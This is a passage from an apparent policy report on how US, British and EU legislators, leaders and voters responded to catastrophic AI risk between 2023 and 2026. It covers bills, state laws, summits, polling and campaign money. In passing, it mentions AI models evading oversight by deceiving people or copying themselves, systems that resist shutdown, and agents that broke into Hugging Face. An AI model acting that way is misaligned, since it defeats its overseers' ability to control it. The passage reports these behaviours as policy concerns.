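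Multiplying these figures shows that speeches about AI and work tripled, from 0.19% to 0.57% of all speeches, while other speeches about AI rose from 0.87% to 1.13%. Work therefore accounts for about 60% of the increase. The other speeches presumably include most of what parliamentarians said about catastrophic risk, but they also cover defence, health and deepfakes, so the figures don't show whether attention to catastrophic risk grew or shrank. A researcher could find out by using the same model to identify speeches about extinction or loss of control. In a check of 538 speeches, the model agreed with a human coder 97.8% of the time on whether a speech was about AI and work.

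### Which risks federal documents mention

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives the best available count by type of risk. It covers 684 American federal documents on AI, including bills, executive orders and agency papers, whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. Some were enacted and others only proposed. The scores come from a larger project, described in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), in which researchers classified over 1,000 AI governance documents.

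A language model scored each document on 24 risks. A document got 1 point for a risk it never mentioned, 2 for a brief mention without specific measures, and 3 for measures with clear procedures, which usually take at least a paragraph. The table shows how many documents scored 2 or 3, and how many of those scored 3.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Documents with detailed measures |
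| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 6% | 10 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 48 |
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 49% | 73 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 23% | 62 |
| Exposure to toxic content | 38 | 6% | 17 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 6% | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5% | 7 |

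The risk in the first row is closest to what most researchers worried about catastrophe have in mind, and only ten documents in six years contained detailed measures against it. But federal officials and legislators mentioned it about as often as AI's effects on jobs and the environment, the harms that now dominate public debate, and went into detail slightly more often. They paid more attention to cyberattacks and weapons, which fits the polls in which Americans worried more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own.

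The rows overlap, since one document can mention several risks, and small counts like 38 are sensitive to classification errors. The project chose its language model after comparing several models with human experts on just six documents. If the chosen model wrongly identified the first risk in 2% of the documents that don't mention it, about 13 of the 38 would be mistakes. The paper's appendix also swaps the definitions of the weapons and fraud categories, so the counts of 112 and 160 may be swapped too. Hung and colleagues give one total for the whole period, so their figures can't show whether attention rose or fell after 2023.

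*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) gives special status to provisions on loss of control and on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also separates provisions that act on a risk from those that merely cite new AI models as background. A law that warns of extinction in its preamble and then requires labels on AI-made pictures would not meet the second criterion. Applying these narrower criteria to American bills year by year would come close to measuring how much attention legislators give to catastrophic risk.

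### Congress from the 2023 hearings to the moratorium vote

Without such a measure, we have to look at what Congress did. The Senate subcommittee that heard Altman in May 2023 held six hearings on the oversight of AI over two years. According to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), the first three covered rules, principles and legislation for AI in general, the next two covered journalism and election deepfakes, and the last was for testimony from industry insiders. Six hearings are too few to establish a trend, but the subcommittee turned to more immediate harms within about a year.

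In the autumn of 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, also ran nine private "AI Insight Forums" for senators, one of which covered doomsday scenarios. He and three colleagues, the senators most involved with the subject, published their conclusions in May 2024, a year after the first hearing. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) reports that they wanted an assessment of how likely artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental tasks) is and how large its risks would be, followed by policy based on the answers.

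The second Trump administration shifted federal AI policy towards competition. In January 2025 the president revoked his predecessor's order on AI, which included reporting requirements for advanced models, and issued one meant to strengthen American dominance. Competition with China became a common argument in Congress too. In September 2026 the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that the laboratories could choose to slow down, but that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its lead over China (WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026)).

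The most lopsided vote on AI in these years had little to do with catastrophic risk and is not evidence that senators feared superintelligence. In 2025 some Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws, later cut to five years and limited to states that wanted federal broadband grants. That July the Senate voted 99–1 against including the measure in a budget bill. *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that many senators objected to overriding the states on matters such as child safety and copyright.

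House Republicans then considered putting the moratorium into the annual defence bill, but decided against it. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who opposed the moratorium, welcomed the news and told Fox News that Congress could start on a national standard "by banning chat bots for minors" (Fox News' *State-level AI rules survive — for now — as Senate sinks moratorium*). In December 2025 President Trump instead ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. His order spared certain areas of state law, including child safety and data centre infrastructure. Stanford HAI's list of these areas does not include the safety of frontier models.

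Still, the moratorium's defeat mattered for catastrophic risk, because less than three months later California passed a law on such risk that the moratorium was designed to block. It is unclear whether a campaign about one AI harm can help with another, but this one seems to have done so. Senators who wanted to protect children preserved states' power to regulate frontier models, probably without thinking much about those models.

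### Bills that name a catastrophe

Hawley also addressed catastrophic risk directly. In 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who had chaired the May 2023 hearing, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Under the bill, the Department of Energy would evaluate the likelihood of various AI incidents. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that the bill lists loss of control among them.

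More bills followed in 2026. The table lists the bill mentioned above and four from *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a review of the agenda by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would do about catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Have the Department of Energy evaluate the likelihood of loss of control |
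| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (Republican) | Let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that poses "an imminent catastrophic risk" |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat) | Make companies able to shut systems down, and let the Homeland Security Secretary order it after certain catastrophic incidents |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new agency can regulate it |
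| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | Khanna (Democrat) | Prohibit models capable of improving themselves until federal safeguards exist |

In September 2026, Sanders and Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", meaning forced dissolution, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence. It is close to what MIRI and ControlAI have asked for and goes much further than the Senate's request for an assessment two years earlier.

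The bill's reach depends on its definition of superintelligence, which published accounts describe differently. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the term covers a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Crowell & Moring mention other criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured computer systems without permission and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had already shown that they could get into secured systems. If any one criterion is enough, the ban might cover systems that companies already have, which would make it much harder to pass. If a system must meet several, the bill would be closer to the ban on superintelligence that its title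 describes.

A bill is weak evidence of attention, since one member can introduce it without persuading anyone else. By November, 11 of the House's 435 members, from both parties, had co-sponsored FRONTIER. In September, WYSO reported that leaders of both parties had shown little interest in earlier proposals, including one Jay Obernolte wrote with the Democrat Lori Trahan. Republicans disagreed among themselves about what to do, and Democrats seemed content to wait until they controlled at least one chamber.

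### Congress after the midterms

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new Congress meets in January 2027, so activity since the election has mostly been preparation.

Part of this preparation concerns catastrophic risk. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and investigate quickly when an AI system malfunctions. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. House Democratic committee leaders have also asked five frontier companies to tell Congress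 about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them (National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*). The companies can ignore this request, at least until the Democrats can issue subpoenas.

The new Congress also includes Scott Wiener, who won a House seat in November and wants federal rules against catastrophic AI risk. As a state senator, he wrote California's bills on frontier models. A politician who has built a career on an issue has reasons to keep pursuing it after the public has lost interest.

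Other AI issues are competing with catastrophic risk for legislators' time. A bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres cleared a Senate vote by 73 to 25 on 9 November and now awaits amendments. A spy scandal involving the head of the chipmaker Nvidia took up much of the month and strengthened the push for tighter controls on chip exports to China. House leaders of both parties want those controls in the defence bill. National Law Review expects measures on children's online safety and chip exports to have the best chances of becoming law. There may also be no single committee to coordinate work on AI. Lau and colleagues note that Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, had left open the possibility of a special panel on AI, but that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own authority.

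Even if every Democrat votes for a bill, it also needs four Republican votes in the Senate to reach the 60 that end a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto takes 11 Republican votes in the Senate and about 31 in the House. President Trump has opposed binding safety rules for AI. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) therefore predicts that Congress will rely on hearings, subpoenas and its power over agency budgets rather than sweeping new AI laws.

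Even successful bills can take longer than public attention lasts. Hung and colleagues found that several federal AI measures took over a year from proposal to enactment, and the slowest took 664 days, or about 22 months. If public concern has a half-life of 14 months, which is compatible with YouGov's polls, a third of any temporary rise would remain after 22 months. If the half-life is six months, 8% would remain. These comparisons are rough, because legislators' concern may fade at a different rate than the public's, and the slowest measure was an uncontroversial one about flood forecasting. By the time a bill introduced in response to the warnings of September 2026 comes to a vote, if it ever does, much of the alarm will probably have faded, unless something new sustains it.

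### California, New York and the other states

State legislatures have been busier. Stanford HAI counted one state law on AI in 2016, 49 in 2023 and 131 in 2024, and its 2026 report counts 150 in 2025. These totals omit AI laws whose final text doesn't contain the phrase "artificial intelligence".

Very few of these laws concern catastrophe. Stanford HAI highlights SB 53, a Californian law on frontier models, but the others it highlights mostly cover subjects such as discrimination in hiring and housing, chatbots that give mental health advice or act as companions, sexual deepfakes, and labels for AI-made images. One, in Montana, protects people's right to use computing power. No one has published a tally by subject, but even if five of the 150 laws from 2025 dealt with catastrophic risk, they would make up only about 3%. Legislators can write a deepfake law around a victim and an offence,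 but to prevent a disaster that hasn't happened they have to regulate how companies behave beforehand, which draws much more opposition.

California's first attempt to legislate on catastrophic AI risk, SB 1047, passed the legislature, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which is sceptical of the arguments for existential risk, describes the bill as aimed largely at that risk. The bill's own term was "critical harms", such as mass casualties from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks that cause at least $500 million in damage. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down fully and to hire independent auditors every year.

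California legislators continued to address catastrophic AI risk after the veto, partly because Newsom commissioned a report on how the state should regulate frontier AI. The report, published in June 2025, warned of irreversible harms, including biological and nuclear misuse, and proposed transparency rules and whistleblower protections. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. It omits the vetoed bill's requirements to have a shutdown mechanism and hire outside auditors.

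SB 53 defines catastrophic risk much more broadly than extinction. The definition covers incidents in which a frontier model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by evading its developer's control. Harm on the scale of a bad industrial accident could qualify. The low threshold probably helped the law pass, since a legislator can support it without believing that AI might end humanity. The law's duties still apply to the companies that would build a superintelligence.

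New York followed at the end of 2025 with the RAISE Act, a similar law for frontier developers. The change of control in Congress makes federal law less likely to override these state laws, because Democratic proposals mostly treat federal rules as a minimum that states may exceed. National Law Review expects laws in California, New York, Colorado, Texas and Illinois to continue to set the standard companies have to meet.

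### Britain and the European Union

British parliamentarians also reacted to the pause letter in 2023. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) quotes Damian Collins, a Conservative MP, who cited the letter in a debate on a data protection bill and argued that companies should have to show that their systems are safe. In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones dismissed the government's plans as "toothless exhortation" by regulators and complained that some areas had no regulator at all. A letter about catastrophic risk prompted at least the first of these quoted remarks, but neither is about extinction, so a search of Hansard, Parliament's official record, for words like "extinction" would miss them.

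Labour won the 2024 election with a promise of binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but no such law was in force two years later. British legislators have often talked about catastrophic risk but passed very little legislation on it. ControlAI's campaign among parliamentarians has also led to few laws so far, since it is easier for them to sign a statement than to find time for a bill.

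The European Union has gone furthest in turning concern about catastrophic AI risk into legal duties. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to assess and reduce those risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. *The Loss of Control Playbook* notes that the code lists loss of control among the systemic risks.

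The EU has since delayed the part of the Act that covers high-risk uses such as hiring, but kept the duties for general-purpose models. Colorado similarly postponed its law against algorithmic discrimination until mid-2026. Both delays apply to rules about everyday harms. One likely reason is that these rules affect thousands of ordinary businesses that can complain to their representatives, whereas frontier rules affect a few companies.

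### Laws and offices that remain

Some of the measures that came out of the attention of 2023 have lasted longer than others. President Biden's order on AI was the quickest response, but his successor revoked it less than 15 months later. SB 53 and the European duties took longer, but they stay in force until a legislature votes to change them. They also require developers to report incidents, which provides a steady supply of information and gives officials and legislators reasons to return to the subject. In the model of inflow and forgetting, this raises the floor.

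The United States and Britain set up the first two AI safety institutes in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley Park summit. Japan, Canada, South Korea and others pledged their own at the Seoul summit six months later. In 2025 both of the original institutes dropped "safety" from their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The American body has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026).

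Both institutes still operate. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that the American one focuses mainly on risks such as weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, whereas South Korea's institute includes loss of control in its mandate. The paper finds only weak evidence for most parts of the loss-of-control argument, and warns that regulators who overestimate the risk may neglect harms they can already measure. It recommends more research on loss of control, which an institute with staff and access to models is well placed to do.

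However, the American centre could stay open and still lose its purpose. WilmerHale expects the new Congress to ask how the centre's mission has changed, which evaluations it now performs, and whether changes in leadership and staff have weakened its independence. Congress also sets agencies' budgets, so the centre, unlike California's law, depends on legislators continuing to think it is worth funding.

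## What leaders say about the risk, and how the parties divide

In November 2023 the United States, China and 26 other countries agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In February 2025 US Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. By September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies were asking for a slower pace, and President Trump was refusing. Over those three years American liberals became much more worried about AI ending humanity, while conservatives did not.

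### How leaders' statements change opinion

Few people can work out on their own whether a future AI system might escape its makers' control. Most people judge such a remote danger by what politicians, experts or executives they trust say about it. These signals are called elite cues. When leaders change what they say, public opinion can shift even when the danger has not changed.

The political scientist John Zaller, in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), divided persuasion into two steps. A person has to receive a message and then accept it, which she is less likely to do if it clashes with her political values. The chance that it persuades her is therefore

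$$P(\text{persuaded}) = P(\text{receives}) \times P(\text{accepts} \mid \text{receives})$$

Suppose 60% of liberals and 60% of conservatives hear a left-wing senator warn about superintelligence. If half of those liberals and a tenth of those conservatives accept the warning, he persuades 30% of all liberals and 6% of all conservatives. The same warning from a speaker whom only conservatives trusted could persuade 6% of liberals and 30% of conservatives.

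Zaller expected that when leaders of both parties agree, people who follow politics closely would shift their opinions in the same direction, whatever their party. When leaders disagree, he expected these people to divide along party lines, because they know best what their own side thinks.

An elite cue may have raised concern about AI in Britain in 2023. When YouGov first asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, in 2016, 5% chose robots or AI. Soon after the extinction statement, YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reported a sudden rise and linked it to the experts' warnings. But ChatGPT had come out in late 2022, so people may have been reacting to the technology too.

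### Four summits

The four international AI summits each ended with a declaration, which makes it possible to compare what governments were willing to sign.

| Summit | What governments agreed about the gravest risks | Did the United States sign? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | The most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, through misuse or loss of control | Yes |
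| Seoul, May 2024 | "Severe risks" could come from models that help make biological or chemical weapons, or that evade human oversight | Yes |
| Paris, February 2025 | Nothing specific; the text praises the two earlier summits and turns to access, jobs and energy use | No |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI should be secure and trustworthy, in general terms | Yes |

Seoul was in some ways the high point. Ministers there described how a model might evade oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Sixteen companies promised to define the level at which they would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

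The later weakening came partly from the choice of hosts and guests. France wanted to attract investment, India wanted poorer countries to have access to AI, and both invited many governments that had no frontier laboratories. The original signatories may still have been worried, even though the later text was vague enough for most of the world to sign.

The declarations also seem to have had little effect on the public. In YouGov's polls, concern about extinction rose in the spring after Paris, when it should have dropped if Americans had followed Vance's lead. Few people have heard of a summit declaration, so in Zaller's formula the chance of receiving the message is close to zero.

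### Washington and London

Even in 2023, neither the British nor the American government focused only on catastrophe. Before hosting the Bletchley summit, Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, warned in a speech that humanity could, in the most extreme case, lose control of AI completely. He added that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet, and that Britain would not rush to regulate. Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, argued in London the week of the summit that harms such as faulty algorithms and deepfakes could also feel "existential" to the people they hurt.

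By early 2025 both countries were emphasising growth. Keir Starmer's government published a plan to spread AI through the British economy, then joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris declaration, though for a different reason. A British spokesperson said the text was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security, which is closer to a complaint that the summit took the dangers too lightly. British policy has changed less since then than the rhetoric around it. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed no bill on frontier models.

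The American position in the autumn of 2026 was less clear, because the president and his administration sent different signals. In mid-September Trump said he saw no threat in AI, according to Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество*. The Los Angeles Times reported that he objected to a slowdown mainly because China might gain an advantage. Yet on 25 September his government announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Two days earlier, Altman and Amodei had briefed the United Nations Security Council. The Associated Press reported that heads of AI firms described the technology there as a possible risk to everyone.

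On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press reported that day that he had again rejected slowing AI down (*Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*). But a new federal Super Intelligence Force met for the first time in October, commissioned a report on the risks of AI in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and ordered work on a system for reporting incidents (Hashim and Irwin 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

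These measures make the administration look more worried than the president sounds. Voters are much more likely to hear the president than to read about a commissioned report, so his words are probably the stronger elite cue.

### Altman and Amodei since 2023

Sam Altman's public position has changed more on regulation than on the danger. He told the Senate in May 2023 that his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world" (Gizmodo's *70% of Trump Voters Think AI Threatens Humanity, Poll Finds*). At that hearing he proposed a government agency to license the most powerful models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring official approval before a release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reported that he, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk agreed in September 2026 that it was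 time to pace development.

Amodei's estimate of the danger has hardly changed. In a 2023 podcast interview, he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10% to 25%. At an Axios event in September 2025, he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. He called the Paris summit a missed opportunity. But his list of demands has grown, from testing and disclosure to coordination on how fast companies build new models.

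The volume of warnings was, broadly, high in 2023, lower in 2025 and high again in 2026. Amodei's views did not closely follow that pattern, and Altman's did only partly, but someone who noticed only the headlines would think that both men had grown calmer and then alarmed again. Reporters have less reason to quote a man who repeats his estimate than one who changes it, so public concern can fade while experts stay as worried as ever.

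### Do the executives mean it?

*AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026) reports that David Sacks, while he was Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. A safety audit that costs $10 million would be a nuisance to Anthropic but might put a start-up out of business. Warnings of extinction also make a product sound very powerful, which may appeal to investors, and a slowdown would suit whichever company is ahead. Citation Needed, a project that tracks technology money in politics, notes that critics suspect Anthropic's preferred policies would help its business.

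However, some executives were worried before they had anything to sell, and many scientists who signed the extinction statement had no stake in an AI company. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* reports that Anthropic also gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

The donation doesn't settle the question, because a company seeking rules that hurt its rivals would also donate. Altman's change of position on licensing is ambiguous too. Licensing would have suited OpenAI better in 2023, when it was further ahead, than in 2025, but a sincere person could also have decided that official approvals would let China take the lead. A company's support for a rule that hurt it more than its competitors would be stronger evidence of sincerity.

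OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of the main donors to Leading the Future, the largest campaign group opposed to strict AI regulation. His donations would be odd if OpenAI's warnings were a scheme to get regulation, and also if the warnings were wholly sincere, unless he and Altman disagree. Most likely the motives are mixed and differ from one executive to the next.

A warning's effect on public opinion depends on whether listeners accept it, and most Americans don't trust the people giving it. But a politician can repeat an executive's warning and use it against him. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, said in his victory speech that "tech titans build bunkers" while warning that their own creation risks human extinction (NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*). A voter who would dismiss the warning as marketing from Altman may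 believe it when Ossoff presents it as an admission of guilt.

### Liberals and conservatives change places

In 2023, conservatives were at least as worried about AI catastrophe as liberals. By 2026 they were less worried on every measure in the table below. "Left" stands for liberals, Democrats or people who voted for the Democratic presidential candidate, depending on the poll, and "right" for their counterparts.

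| Poll | Date | Left | Right | Left minus right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov) | 2023 | 42% | 45% | −3 |
| AI threatens humanity (Reuters/Ipsos) | May 2023 | 60% | 70% | −10 |
| Concerned about a technology ending humanity (YouGov) | February 2026 | 46% | 37% | +9 |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov) | September 2026 | 61% | 44% | +17 |
| At least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity (Politico) | September 2026 | 72% | 61% | +11 |
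| AI development should pause (Politico) | September 2026 | 58% | 44% | +14 |
| The risks of AI are very serious (YouGov) | September 2026 | 53% | 29% | +24 |

The best evidence comes from the two rows for YouGov's question about AI ending humanity. The gap moved by 20 points, nearly all of it because of a 19-point rise among liberals. Even if each poll included only 250 liberals, the margin of error on that rise would be about 11 points after weighting. Reuters/Ipsos and Politico asked different questions, so their levels aren't comparable, but their gaps are comparable if the wording affects both sides about equally. Those gaps also moved by about 20 points.

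This is partisan sorting, in which supporters of different parties move apart on an issue they once agreed on. It began before the warnings of September 2026. In February, YouGov found a nine-point gap when it asked about technology in general. In December 2025, a Fox News poll found that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points from two years earlier. Worry had risen by ten points among Democrats and 11 among independents (Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*). If Democrats and Republicans each make up a bit over two-fifths of voters, worry among Republicans must have risen by only about three points.

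Independents moved as much as Democrats, which suggests that worry was rising generally and something held Republicans back, probably the example of a president who was promoting AI and dismissing its dangers. If the cause had been Democratic leaders persuading their own voters to worry, independents should have moved less. The September figures from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) fit this explanation, since 45% of independents called the risks very serious, closer to the Democrats' 53% than to the Republicans' 29%. But the polls on extinction don't give figures for independents, and people on the left may also have soured on AI because its richest backers gave money to Trump.

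The partisan split could also reflect a general hostility to AI on the left rather than a view about extinction. In September 2026, about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half of them a year earlier, compared with about four in ten Republicans (Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*). A pollster could distinguish general hostility from the influence of leaders' cues by comparing the partisan gap among people who pay attention to politics with the gap among people who don't. If leaders' cues are responsible, the gap should be wider among those who pay attention.

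The Clearer Thinking study of October 2025 found that political alignment had no significant effect on people's overall concern about AI. But its sample was small, and its measure of concern averaged worries as different as inequality and the suffering of AI systems, so it could easily have missed a difference between the parties in concern about extinction.

### Agreement about the danger, disagreement about a pause

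Politico's poll divided more evenly on the danger than YouGov's. In the breakdown published by The Blaze, which sorted people by their vote in 2024, 17% on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and nearly equal shares saw a moderate risk. Most of the difference came from the category in between, a "significant" risk, which 26% on the left and 17% on the right chose. (Interfax gives the left's total as 70%, slightly lower than the sum of these categories.)

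The left and right disagreed more clearly about what to do. On the left, 58% wanted to pause AI development and 28% wanted to continue, while the right split 44% to 40%. At that point, a slight plurality of Trump's own voters favoured the pause he had rejected, even though they had heard his view.

The argument about China may explain why Republicans who see a danger are reluctant to slow down. In the AP-NORC poll, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to consider competition with other countries highly important. But the argument doesn't persuade most of the public. When Reuters/Ipsos asked people which mattered more, 73% chose safe and responsible development and 23% chose staying ahead of other countries, according to The Straits Times.

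Republicans also hear a different cue from Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser. In October 2025 he signed the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, a call to ban the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Other signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The demands in these open letters have grown since 2023, when signatories of the pause letter asked for a six-month pause and those of the extinction statement asked for nothing specific. The governments' declarations became vaguer over the same period.

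In September 2026 Bannon and Bernie Sanders were the main speakers at a forum in Washington called the Pro-Human Assembly. Sanders said Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties. Such an alliance could keep the issue from becoming partisan, since a Republican can worry about superintelligence without agreeing with a Democrat. Polls so far show little sign of Bannon's influence. In April 2026, 57% of Republicans who identified with Trump's MAGA movement viewed AI favourably, compared with 53% of all Republicans (Fox News (2026)).

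People who worry about AI don't yet clearly favor either party. In that Fox News poll, 51% thought the Democrats would handle AI better and 46% the Republicans, a gap within the margin of error. By October, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI in the AP-NORC poll, yet few Americans thought either party had an advantage on the issue. Voters may have noticed that politicians in both parties were taking money from the industry.

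### Who pays for the two campaigns

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation in 2026. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money directly to candidates. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, supports a single, light set of federal rules. It copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which had spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024, partly to defeat candidates sceptical of crypto. Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First to oppose Leading the Future.

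| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic and its staff |
| Fundraising the network claims | $125 million in the second half of 2025 | Over $80 million by June 2026 |
| Raised by the main super PAC, from official filings | $75.5 million by March 2026 | $4.9 million by September 2026 |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million (its own figure) |
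| Congressional candidates backed who won | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

Four people had given over 99% of Leading the Future's money by the end of March 2026. According to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), Andreessen and Horowitz had given $25 million each and the Brockmans $12.5 million each. In the first quarter of 2026, Leading the Future received $25.2 million, all of it from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz except $225,222 in bank interest (Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026)).

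Claims about fundraising need more caution. The $125 million that NOTUS (2026) reports for late 2025 is the network's own figure and includes affiliated non-profits. The super PAC's own filings account for only about $50 million of it. On the other side, Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) also reports a group's own claim. Public First Action is a non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors, so most of that money doesn't appear in its super PACs' filings. Those filings do show $1 million from Amodei and large gifts from several of his employees (Transformer).

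Both campaigns therefore depend on people who make their living from AI. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors have contributed over $180 million to such groups. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go towards elections, but money for a group's other work can free up other donations for its campaigns.

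### What the money achieved

Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law on frontier AI, was the industry's main target. The two networks spent $21.3 million on his congressional primary, over 40% of the $50.7 million that Sledge found they had spent on all primaries. NDTV Profit reports that Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. He lost in June, even though the network supporting him spent more.

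The victory hurt Leading the Future. By the end of that month, Public First Action said it had raised $20 million in ten days, which its organisers credited to anger at the spending against candidates who favour regulation. Brockman abandoned a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future after OpenAI's employees protested. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. Hashim and Irwin found that the group reported no new donations in the third quarter.

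It also retreated from contested races. Sledge calculated that by late October only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to competitive general elections. That makes the win counts in the table misleading, because many of the 41 winners were in safe seats and would have won anyway. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that crypto and AI groups together had backed the losing side in nine of the first 12 competitive races called. However, much of that money came from crypto, and Republicans were losing almost everywhere.

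Leading the Future's most embarrassing defeat was in South Carolina, where Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Two committees linked to the group spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). In Florida, the group spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship but came out in favour of state AI laws that its donors oppose.

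This spending probably did little to change what voters think about catastrophic AI risk. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported that Leading the Future planned ads about subjects such as immigration and economic opportunity, even if that meant not mentioning AI. The message about AI was for politicians, who could see from the Bores race what might happen to them if they wrote a strict AI law.

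Many Democrats drew the opposite lesson from November. Greg Casar, who chairs the party's progressive caucus in the House, called the results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". Hardly any voters said AI had decided their vote, but legislators who believe it did will act on that belief. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members to fear being on the wrong side of voters more than they fear the industry's money.

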